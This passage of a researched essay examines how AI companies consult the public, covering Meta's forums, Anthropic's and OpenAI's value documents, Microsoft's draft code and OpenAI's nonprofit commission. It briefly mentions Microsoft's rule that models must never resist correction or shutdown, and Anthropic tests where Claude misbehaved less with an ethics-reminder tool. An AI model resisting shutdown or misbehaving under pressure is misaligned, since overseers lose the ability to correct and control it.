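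Outsiders can check whether Horizon has the tool, but not whether Meta would have added it anyway. On its page about the forum, updated in March 2026, Meta calls the exercise a pilot to "establish proof of concept" and does not report what it decided about video recordings or the moderation course. Meta promises to publish updates on how it uses the forums, so it could easily have listed the main proposals and its decision on each.

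### Chatbots, romance and a warmer view of AI

Participants in the 2023 forum discussed, among other things, how human a chatbot should seem and whether it should use a person's past conversations. According to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), most would allow this use as long as people were informed.

The forum also discussed whether informed users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots, a question close to the one that later divided OpenAI from its well-being council. In one group that Democracy Technologies watched, the first speaker had no objection. Another found the idea creepy but suggested that it might do less harm than prostitution. Some participants were unsure why Meta was consulting them or what it would do with the results, and Meta had not committed to any particular follow-up. Kris Rose, Meta's head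 of governance insights, called the concern about the company's commitment "a fair question".

Participants also gave their general views of AI. Of the statements they rated, they agreed least across the four countries that people would feel less lonely with chatbots. In Germany, 31 percent agreed before the discussions and 39 percent afterwards. After the discussions, more participants in every country thought that AI had a positive impact, and later forums had the same result. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares ten national samples from 2023 to 2025. The share with a positive view rose in all ten, with increases ranging from 1 point in South Africa to 12 points in Turkey.

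This pattern is relevant to anyone who suspects that such forums serve to build public acceptance, especially since the British dialogue on self-driving cars did not produce a steady rise in approval. One possible explanation is that people learned how useful AI can be. But in the forum on AI glasses, participants learned definitions better than they learned how the technology works. The share who could define a "hallucination", a false statement that an AI model presents as fact, rose from 38 to 55 percent, while the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12 to 13 percent. Other possible explanations are that some people had no opinion at first and that others came to associate AI with an enjoyable weekend.

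The rise in approval during each forum was also too small to offset a wider decline in opinion. Among Americans, 54.4 percent held a positive view of AI at the end of Meta's 2023 forum, but only 47.2 percent did at the end of the 2025 forum. The lab reports this as a fall of 9.7 points, but its own figures give 7.2. The comparison is rough because the two forums recruited different people and discussed different products.

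### AI glasses from the wearer's side

Participants can also turn against a feature. When 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which Meta was already selling, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked them about three ways to control what the glasses record.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer controls when the AI processes the surroundings, and it records only on command | 72.5% | 85.5% |
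| The glasses work out what to record but ask the wearer first | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide for themselves when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% |

Opposition to the last proposal rose from 55 to 73 percent, mostly because people who had been neutral or had no opinion came to oppose it. Stanford published this result even though it would be of little use to a company that wanted to sell glasses that constantly monitor their surroundings.

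However, all three proposals describe the glasses from the wearer's point of view. The second, for example, would have the glasses "interrupt my experience" to ask permission. A stranger on a bus who doesn't want to be on film gains little if the wearer, rather than the software, decides to record. Many participants worried about bystanders' privacy, but none of the three proposals would let a bystander refuse to be recorded.

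The proposals also gave participants no clear way to reject the product. Someone who thought companies shouldn't sell such glasses would probably support the strictest option, and would then count among the 85.5 percent in favour of control by the wearer. Meta could cite that figure as support for a design, although some of the people counted in it might not want the glasses at all. Whether people wanted the glasses was a reasonable question, since no more than 39 percent expected them to help with what they wanted or needed to do, either in daily life or at work.

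The forum asked who should decide how people use AI glasses in public. After the forum, 68 percent of participants supported leaving it to individuals, guided by social norms, 39 percent supported government decisions and 24 percent supported company decisions. Letting the AI assistant decide was the least popular choice, at 20 percent. Yet 64.5 percent opposed having no rules, up from 48 percent beforehand. Meta could cite the support for individual choice to argue for leaving its customers alone, while a legislator could cite the opposition to having no rules to argue for a law.

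The forum mainly helped people choose a side on government decisions, without moving the group much towards or away from regulation. Support for government decisions rose by 7 points, but the share with no opinion fell by about the same amount, and the average rating on the ten-point scale hardly changed.

### Six companies and one forum on AI agents

In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The forum brought together 503 people in India and the United States. The Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions vetted the briefings, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Outside review like this makes it harder for any one company to slip its preferred arguments into the materials.

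Participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those if agents had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that ask about a user's cultural norms to agents that guess them from location or language.

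The companies' public responses contained no specific commitments. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Rob Sherman of Meta said the forum reinforced how companies and researchers could work together. Neither named a product that would change. It is also unclear which of the six companies participants should hold responsible if nothing happens.

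The request for approval is easy to check, since anyone can ask an agent to buy something and see whether it asks permission before paying. But PayPal and DoorDash have their own reasons to want this, because customers will demand refunds for purchases they never approved. An approval button would show that a product matches what participants wanted, but not that they influenced it. A company's announcement that it had planned to let agents pay without asking, and dropped the plan because of the forum, would be better evidence of influence.

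The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both assume that companies will release agents. Companies were already releasing them by then, as CIP acknowledged in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, its account of its own part in the project. The forum could still influence settings and safeguards, but it came too late to advise on whether agents were ready for the public. Stanford planned a larger forum with more companies for 2026.

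### Ovadya's defence and his critics' objection

Aviv Ovadya, who has long argued that technology platforms should let representative groups of the public help govern them, has defended Meta's forums with reservations. In *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (Ovadya, 2023), he called the virtual reality pilot "far from perfect, including in its democratic bona fides" but "a valuable first step". He thinks companies can keep a deliberation independent by paying an outside organisation to run it. He had worked with Twitter on a similar pilot and was advising an OpenAI grant programme, both of which he disclosed, so he knows the field well but also wants these experiments to continue.

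The published results partly support him. Meta's forums have produced findings that the company probably would not have chosen, such as growing opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record. In the virtual reality forum, more than 80 percent of participants thought the experts presented different views in a balanced way. But 20 percent of participants in the glasses forum thought the discussion software sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions. Most disagreed or were unsure, and those who agreed may have been thinking of the software's ordinary prompts, but it would be worth finding out what gave them this impression.

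Canning Malkin, a researcher who studies how citizens' assemblies set their agendas, is more concerned with decisions made before the discussion starts. Malkin told Democracy Technologies that when governments convene deliberations, "a ceiling has been set" on the discussion before they choose the experts or participants. According to the publication, private sponsors complicate this further because they choose both the issue and when to consult. Ovadya and Malkin can both be right, because a company could run a fair discussion of a question it had made too narrow. Participants' ratings are good evidence of the discussion's fairness but not of what it left out.

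Ovadya also does not think that Meta has handed over much power. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) ranks arrangements from level 0, where an organisation decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system controls even when and how to consult people. It puts Meta's forums at level 1, where the public informs a decision but the company chooses the question and interprets the answer as it likes. At level 2, the company would have to carry out the public's decision unless it rejected the decision through a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3, it could not reject a decision that was feasible and within the agreed topic. Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta, so the low ranking does not come only from outsiders.

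Meta has described the forums more generously. It introduced them in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) as "a new method for making decisions", and wrote in *Governance Innovation* (March 2026) that they "place more control in the hands of users". At level 1 of Ovadya and colleagues' scale, users have no control. Meta could give them some, since it already accepts its Oversight Board's binding rulings on individual posts.

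### Why the answers stall inside companies

Even staff who want to use the public's answers can find it difficult. Groves and colleagues interviewed people at AI companies between September 2022 and January 2023, before most of Meta's forums, and found little public participation of any kind. Interviewees most often mentioned consulting outside experts rather than ordinary people. Many remembered projects at their own company only vaguely.

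Public participation usually began when a team ran into a specific design problem, and nobody had the job of passing the lessons on to other teams. Staff who championed it often had to justify it to colleagues as a source of revenue. One interviewee was interested in doing more but expected other research, such as making language models more truthful, to take priority.

The most worrying story came from someone at a large company whose project had enough money and support, but the support came with pressure to reach the desired result. The interviewee recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. This is one person's account, and Groves and colleagues do not name the company. But it suggests that a sponsor could influence the outcome without biasing the briefing or the experts, by repeating the exercise until the public agrees. If the company published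 only the last attempt, outsiders would not notice. Meta's arrangement with Stanford offers some protection because the lab publishes the results, but announcing each forum and its questions in advance would offer more.

Interviewees also doubted that bad publicity would force companies to improve. One said that five years of critical headlines about the industry "didn't affect share price, or revenue". If that is right, companies have less to fear from ignoring the public than supporters of hosted forums assume. Some companies regarded their methods as commercially valuable, which gave them a reason to keep quiet about participation that went well.

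A question can also be too general for a company to use. One interviewee described a project where members of the public discussed the benefits and harms of AI models at a high level. The discussion lacked focus, and the company did not think it had a useful effect. Product teams got clearer feedback when they asked about a particular product, but by that stage a company has usually decided to build it. Companies face the same choice between general and specific questions when they ask the public to help write rules for their models.

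Meta tends to choose broad topics for its forums. It looks for ones that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product", and says the results may influence many decisions over time. Broad topics let the public discuss principles before the details are settled. They also make it easy for a product team to assume that the answers are meant for someone else, and hard for participants to find out later whether anyone used them.

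## Outside input into the written values of AI models

Decisions about the values of AI models sometimes leave a public record, as few other product decisions do. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document about how their models should behave and occasionally revise it. If the company consults outsiders between two versions, anyone can compare the versions and look for sentences that changed.

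### How a document shapes a model

Anthropic calls its document a constitution. In the training method the company introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle from the constitution, and revises it. Anthropic then trains the model on the revised answers. In a second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and further training rewards answers like those it picked. The early constitution was a list of short principles suited to this procedure. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a much longer text that explains the company's reasons and describes the character it wants Claude to have.

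OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, is closer to a rulebook. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each rule has a level of authority. A few hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, apply whatever the user wants. Most of the others are defaults that a user can change, so ChatGPT is normally polite but will insult a user who asks for a comic "roast". Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final text. The company says it has made many changes because of public feedback. One of the three goals at the start of the Spec is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate", which presumably means keeping the public and governments willing to let the company do its work.

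A changed sentence is limited evidence of outside influence, because the company may have planned the change before it asked anyone, and the model may not follow the new wording. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and admits that training sometimes teaches them something else. People may also have liked a sentence that stayed the same, so the lack of a change doesn't prove that the company ignored them. A convincing case of influence would therefore include the outsiders' request, the old and new wording, the company's reason for the change, and a test showing that the model behaves differently.

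### The public constitution of 2023

Anthropic ran the first large experiment of this kind in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), the non-profit that later helped vet the briefings for the six-company forum on AI agents. They put the request "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" to about 1,000 American adults, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The sample roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region.

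Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on short statements and can add their own, but cannot reply to one another. The software groups people who vote alike, which lets the organisers look for statements that every group supports. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support, and reworded them as principles for training a model. The exercise recorded opinions that people already had or formed while voting, because, unlike a deliberative poll, it gave them no briefing and no experts to question.

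*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) found that about half of the ideas in a constitution based on public input overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on balanced, objective answers and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often than behaviour to avoid.

The drawback of the voting rule was that it favoured statements nearly everyone could accept. Polis identified two main groups of voters, who disagreed about whether AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first and whether it should rank individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither idea entered the public constitution, which was sensible if the aim was a set of rules that most Americans would accept. But a model still has to respond when a user asks about welfare or taxes, and on those questions its response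 depended on whatever had shaped it besides the public constitution.

The organisers then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, such as age and disability, and did about as well as Anthropic's at language and mathematics. People who chatted with both models found them similarly helpful and harmless. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe the matter positively where Anthropic's refused to answer. The public's input therefore changed the model's behaviour without making it noticeably less useful. All the authors worked for Anthropic or CIP and wanted the method to succeed, but the comparison was fair in that both models went through the same process.

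Anthropic built the public's model for research, and there is no sign that it ever offered the model to customers. But when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported in the documentation that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution, and it credited this experiment as the source. This is unusually clear evidence of influence, because the host itself identified the addition and its source. The change was small, though, since few people object to a chatbot that is considerate towards disabled users, and Anthropic still decided the rest of the constitution. Even this principle has been hard to trace since the 2026 rewrite, because readers can no longer compare two similar lists.

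CIP described public input into model behaviour as crucial and called the project a pilot. The public wrote a constitution, and Anthropic adopted the parts it liked. If Anthropic had used the public constitution in Claude, with a right to reject particular principles for stated reasons, the project would have come near level 2 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues use to rank democratic control.

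### OpenAI's survey of a thousand people

OpenAI began by asking people to react to particular answers. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and some proposed rules. After these pilots, in August 2025, OpenAI published a larger exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), together with the data. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

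Each participant saw between 5 and 20 invented requests on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Differences between the two rankings showed where the Spec might need changing.

Participants and the model applying OpenAI's Model Spec agreed about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure probably overstates how well the Spec matches participants' views. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model had learned from data about human preferences. When a rule in the Spec was vague, the model may have agreed with participants because it relied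 on what it had learned about those preferences.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether the changes brought the ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about an indirect hint of suicide in one conversation. Staff then reviewed the proposals alongside safety policy and product changes that were already under way. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals or ask whether it had understood their views correctly.

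LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a company that sells access to AI models, gives the main decisions.

| What participants wanted | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content written for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | The existing wording had been ambiguous |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Refused | It could enable individual political targeting on a large scale |
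| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product development |

The adopted change was a clarification, which OpenAI defines as a case where participants wanted something that the Spec's principles already allowed. On both points where many participants wanted the company to go further, it declined or waited. OpenAI had also warned that it was less likely to accept changes to rules with more authority. This is understandable for rules against catastrophic harm, but it means the public has the least influence over the rules that users cannot change.

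OpenAI has a good reason for refusing tailored political content. A person ranking answers to a single request sees one letter to one voter, which looks harmless, but OpenAI has to consider what would happen if somebody ordered a million such letters. However, that is a reason to tell participants about the risk and ask them again, as a deliberative poll could. Informed participants might still have wanted the content, and OpenAI would then have had to defend a real difference in values.

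OpenAI was more open about its decisions here than Meta has been about its forums. It explained what it would not do, and it released the data, so other researchers can look for requests that it overlooked. It also promised to include the adopted changes in the next version of the Spec, which is easy to check because past versions are public. Outsiders can't see the internal review, which combined the participants' preferences with changes that OpenAI already planned. A change to political content may have been one of those planned changes.

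### Two opposite answers about erotica

The deferred proposal came back within two months as the plan for erotic chats that the experts on OpenAI's well-being council later opposed. The members of the public whom OpenAI had consulted were broadly in favour of nearly the same product.

OpenAI listed as a limitation of the survey that participants had judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance, the council's main concerns. Nobody asked the public for their views after telling them about these risks. They might have agreed with the council, or many might have said that adults can decide for themselves.

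A company with several forums can pick the answer it prefers. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI did not cite the survey to defend its plan. But it could have done so truthfully, and a reader who knew about only one of the two exercises would have had no reason to suspect the other existed. Publishing all the advice on a product in one place would make this kind of selection harder.

### What a summary leaves out

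In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers returned to the same participants' responses to study why people preferred one answer to another (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning the data, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. They published a full set, which includes conflicting criteria, and a core set with at most four compatible criteria per request.

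One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to cover only economics, without moral or religious comment. Others wanted it to discuss the effects on women's equality, or to explain the Islamic background. The core set includes an instruction to mention gender equality and leaves out the request to avoid moral comment. Either choice is defensible, but a company that trained a model on the core set would be taking a side in a value conflict, and could still say that the rule came from the public.

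Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set often reflects the biases of the dominant views among their participants. They tested both sets on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. When the criteria favoured one answer over another, a typical person agreed a little over 60 percent of the time, against the 50 percent expected by chance. The criteria therefore reflect people's preferences to some extent, but they are poor at predicting what any one person will prefer.

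The full set may be more useful than a percentage of agreement for judging influence, because only the full set lets an outsider ask why a rule follows one group's reason and not another's.

### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

In 2026 Anthropic took a different approach and consulted people who work on moral questions professionally. It met about 15 Christian thinkers in late March, and a meeting in late April included participants from Judaism, Hinduism, Sikhism, Mormonism and the Greek Orthodox Church, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that by 19 May the company had spoken to scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

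Anthropic reasoned that training inevitably shapes a model's character, and that people in religious and philosophical traditions have long thought about how character forms. It asked what it means for an AI to be good, which traits an AI should show and when, and how an AI's character can hold up under pressure, for example when a user wants flattery. It hoped the answers "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests for. It also said that it did not want to align Claude with any one tradition and that it was seeking people with a range of political beliefs.

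Most participants believed the company was sincere. Greg Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith, a group that advises technology companies, recalled the staff saying, "These questions have become too big for us." Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, rejected the charge of ethics washing and called the effort sincere "from what I can tell". He argued that religious thinkers would soon notice a pretence and that the backlash would be hard to recover from. His point about reputation is reasonable, but people who have accepted a flattering invitation are not in the best position to notice a pretence.

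Green was less sure about the results. He said everyone at his meeting wanted to listen, but it was unclear how anyone would use what they had heard. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, doubts it is worth trying to work out whether executives are sincere. She would rather look at whether their conduct is ethical and what their business model encourages them to do. She also worries that religious language around AI makes people more tribal and gives leaders more power to inspire obedience, which would make the company harder to criticise.

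By Véliz's standard, an experiment that Anthropic described in May is the main thing to examine. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, the conversation kept returning to mentors, who can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool for getting a short reminder of its ethical commitments mid-task. Claude often used it just before an action with serious consequences. When the researchers built the tool into the way Claude made decisions, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests.

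Anthropic can trace this specific effect to a particular conversation. The company had not yet worked out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to think, and it published no figures. More importantly, the tool helps Claude act on the commitments it already has but doesn't change them. A rabbi and a humanist who disagree about assisted dying could both approve of the tool and still disagree about what Claude should tell a dying patient.

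The company's question made this kind of effect more likely. It asked how good character forms, and people from many traditions can give advice on method without settling their differences. This was probably a wise place to start, because Anthropic could not adopt one religion's answers for all of Claude's users. But the harder questions are which values the constitution should contain and why a company should write it. Pope Leo XIV raised the second question on 25 May, when he presented an encyclical, a formal letter to the Catholic Church, in which he objects to algorithmic power imposed from above. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah attended the presentation.

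Anthropic's May announcement names no passage of the constitution that changed because of the meetings. The company says it also sought comments from people of different fields and traditions while it was writing the document. Those comments may have mattered more, since the text was not yet final, but readers have only the finished version and would need earlier drafts or a list of the comments with replies to trace their influence. Anthropic planned to consult legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next, and to take up broader questions about work and the distribution of power. Its own interests are more directly at stake in those questions than in a discussion of virtue.

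### Microsoft's draft

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for the models it builds itself and asked the public to comment over six weeks. It had worked on the draft for five to six months and consulted experts. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if they complete the task. Microsoft was not yet training models on it. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company promised a revised version towards the end of the year to guide its models from 2027.

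This order of events is better for outsiders than the others. They can read the text before it affects a model, when Microsoft can easily change a sentence, and can later compare the draft with the revision. The experts' contribution is harder to judge, because they gave their advice before the draft came out.

Suleyman mentioned two questions that were still open about how models should behave towards users: whether AI should respect a user's boundaries, and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* takes a firm position on a more divisive subject, stating that the company's AI is "not conscious" and rejecting the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, calls the company "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could have moral status. People can presumably write to Microsoft to disagree,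 but the company has presented its view as a premise of the code.

If Microsoft softened that statement after the consultation, or explained why it had kept it despite objections, readers would learn something about how much the consultation could affect. They would learn less from better wording on users' boundaries, since Microsoft had asked for help with that. Comparing the two versions would show only what had changed. Readers would also need to see the comments to find out whether the public had influenced the changes.

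## Whether hosted forums delay or replace public rules

Microsoft's code and Anthropic's constitution are rules that companies write for themselves. Outsiders may improve such rules, but the public could still lose if legislators then decide that a law can wait, because a company can rewrite its own rules but cannot repeal a law. This worry applies to good forums as well as bad ones, because a forum that has visibly changed a product is a more convincing reason to leave a company alone than one that has achieved nothing.

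### Doing just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of how companies can head off a law by acting voluntarily. People who want a law have to organise, raise money and lobby. If a company voluntarily improves its conduct, a law would achieve less, and at some point the remaining gain is no longer worth the cost of a campaign. A company that wants to avoid the law will aim to do just enough to reach that point.

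As a hypothetical example, suppose a product does $10 million of harm to the public and a law would prevent all of it. A campaign for the law would cost its supporters $4 million and have an 80 percent chance of success. If the company does nothing, the campaign's expected benefit is $8 million, or $4 million after costs, so it is worth running. Now suppose the company voluntarily prevents $5 million of the harm. A law would prevent only the other $5 million, so the campaign's expected benefit falls to $4 million, the same as its cost. With no expected net gain, the supporters don't campaign, and the company avoids the law by doing half of what it would have required.

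The public is still better off in this example, because it gets a guaranteed $5 million of benefit instead of an average of $4 million from campaigning. The company also gains if the half measure costs it less than the expected cost of the full law.

But the result depends on the improvement being real. If the company appears to prevent $5 million of harm but prevents only $1 million, nobody campaigns and the public is $3 million worse off than if it had fought for the law. The company might also drop the improvement once the threat has passed, and its opponents would have to start again.

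The result also depends on the cost of campaigning. If that cost rises to $6 million, the company needs to prevent only $2.5 million of harm to make a campaign pointless, and the public gains less than it would have at the original cost.

A hosted forum doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it could affect both of these conditions. Respected advisers may make a company's efforts look more substantial than they are. Dialogues also use up campaigners' time, as British groups told Burchell and Cook. But advisers who publish what they learn about a product make it easier to campaign against the product and harder for the company to exaggerate its improvements. Under the model, there is therefore no general reason to expect forums to weaken the case for a law, though a secretive forum is more likely to do so than an open one.

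As evidence for the model, Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when membership of conservation groups rose, which they treated as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. Some of the companies may instead have been responding to the risk that members would boycott them or complain to newspapers. In either case, cutting releases did more to reduce pollution than holding a meeting does by itself.

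A later model, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, adds boycotts and the passage of time. In this model, self-regulation saves the administrative costs of public rules but leads to delays. When no regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits activists and harms companies. Activists can't count on that benefit when there is an active regulator whose rules companies want to avoid.

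### Voluntary action and support for laws

These models assume that people want a law less after a company improves its conduct. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked participants how much they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme by companies and asked again.

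The programmes varied in how much recycled material they required and how many companies took part. Companies would make their containers from 30 percent recycled material in a shallow programme and 70 percent in a deep one. Either half of the companies in the industry or all of them took part.

Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict government rules, especially when every company joined. Malhotra (2019) summarises simulations of how often supporters of regulation would win.

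| Voluntary programme | Supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| None | 68% of cases |
| Shallow, with every company taking part | 16% |
| Deep, with every company taking part | 4% |

The figure fell by 52 points when every company did a little, and by only another 12 when they all did much more. An industry that wants to avoid a law would therefore do best to sign up all its members and ask little of them. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective" and suggests that independent auditors may need to tell the public what companies are really doing.

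The percentages come from simulations, not legislative votes. The researchers also asked people the same question twice, so some may have changed their answer because they assumed the new information was supposed to matter. In a real dispute, campaigners would point out that 30 percent is not very much. The effect on actual laws is probably smaller than these figures suggest, though it would have to be much smaller to be unimportant.

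This evidence bears only indirectly on hosted forums, because the companies in the experiments promised a measurable change in their products, while a company with an ethics board promises only to listen. People might take a board less seriously for that reason, or they might be more impressed by a well-known ethicist than by a promise to use recycled plastic.

No one seems to have published an experiment on whether hearing about an AI company's ethics board lowers people's support for regulation. Such an experiment would have to measure support for a law separately from trust in the company, because people can trust a company more and still want the government to regulate it.

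If the packaging results carry over, a forum hosted by one company should reduce support for public rules less than a forum hosted by many. Axon's ethics board offered no reassurance about other makers of police cameras, so a legislator would still have had a reason to regulate the industry. A joint forum, such as the six-company one on AI agents, is closer to the condition that reduced support the most, so legislators should probably be more careful about treating its result as a substitute for rules.

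### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

In 2025 OpenAI cited one of its own forums to a public official who was deciding whether to intervene in its affairs. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit in 2015, and since 2019 the nonprofit had controlled a commercial subsidiary that could take investment. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to change this structure. The first version would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so both were reviewing the plan.

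On 9 April 2025 more than 50 Californian organisations petitioned their attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt OpenAI's conversion and protect up to $300 billion in charitable assets, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

Six days later OpenAI named the members of a commission to advise its nonprofit. They included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, a large health foundation. Daniel Zingale, who had advised three California governors, coordinated the group, and it had 90 days to produce a preliminary report, according to The Decoder.

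Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, thought the timing suggested that the appointments were only partly about philanthropy. OpenAI needed Bonta's approval, and it had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive the full $40 billion investment. The members were also well suited to reassure people like those who had signed the petition, whether or not OpenAI chose them for that reason.

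The company had asked the commission how its philanthropy could "address long-term systemic issues", while the petitioners were arguing about who would control the business and what the nonprofit should receive for its assets. A commission that kept to its brief could have given excellent advice on grants without addressing either question.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later it rebutted the petition in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which accused powerful detractors, including Elon Musk, of spreading a false story about the company. OpenAI added that, "especially in the face of such detractors", it had increased its contact with nonprofits and created "a commission of respected leaders". The commission would not report for another two months, so OpenAI could not yet cite any advice from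 it. Instead, the company used the members' reputations to support its case to an official who could block the restructuring, much as critics of hosted forums would predict.

The same letter attributes the decision on control to the board's own deliberation, consultation with civic leaders, and talks with the two attorneys general. Some of those leaders may have been commission members. But unlike the commission, the attorneys general could have stopped the plan, so they probably deserve most of the credit, along with the petitioners and others who had kept up the pressure.

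### What the commission did with its brief

The commission behaved more independently than its critics might have expected. According to Newsday, its members decided early not to deal with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, though they talked to the company's senior researchers. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) describes three months of conversations, round tables and community sessions with more than 500 people and 100 organisations. The commission met people in places that AI companies seldom visit, including the farming region of the Central Valley and California's rural north.

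The report acknowledges that some of those people distrusted the exercise itself. Many also complained that organisations consult the public only after making their decisions. At a session in southern California, participants said that OpenAI should both pay community groups and let them help govern how it distributes the money.

In its July report, the commission went beyond philanthropy. It called AI too consequential "to be governed solely by the private sector". It recommended that the two attorneys general continue to oversee the nonprofit after the restructuring, and called their oversight a strength rather than a constraint. It also asked for a fair valuation of any assets transferred, strong rules on conflicts of interest, and regular public reports on whether the nonprofit was achieving its mission. The commission, which OpenAI had mentioned in its defence, therefore endorsed the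 public oversight that OpenAI was trying to satisfy.

However, the commission did not join the petitioners in asking Bonta to halt the conversion. Its report also gave much more space to recommendations on subjects less awkward for the company, from arts funding to AI lessons in libraries, than to control. One of the most urgent recommendations was an emergency fund for struggling community organisations. They may well have needed the money, but a group that hopes for a grant has a reason to go easy on the donor. In the economic model, the fund could make opposition more expensive even if nobody intended it to.

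There is little sign that this happened to the petitioners, and talking to the commission evidently did not require anyone to stop campaigning. The San Francisco Foundation, which had publicised their demands, also took part in one of the commission's listening sessions. The coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, met Bonta in May and then sent him an urgent letter, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

OpenAI's board thanked the commission for "valuable input" and said it would keep listening. Its published reply did not accept or reject any particular recommendation.

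### The attorneys general's terms

The binding commitments came in October. Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI on the 27th, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. Her review had taken more than a year. The terms that Jennings secured, as listed in JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, included:

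- Only the nonprofit can appoint and remove directors of the new commercial company.
- The commercial company must have the same mission as the nonprofit, and must put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests.
- The nonprofit keeps its access to OpenAI's research, intellectual property and operational resources.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

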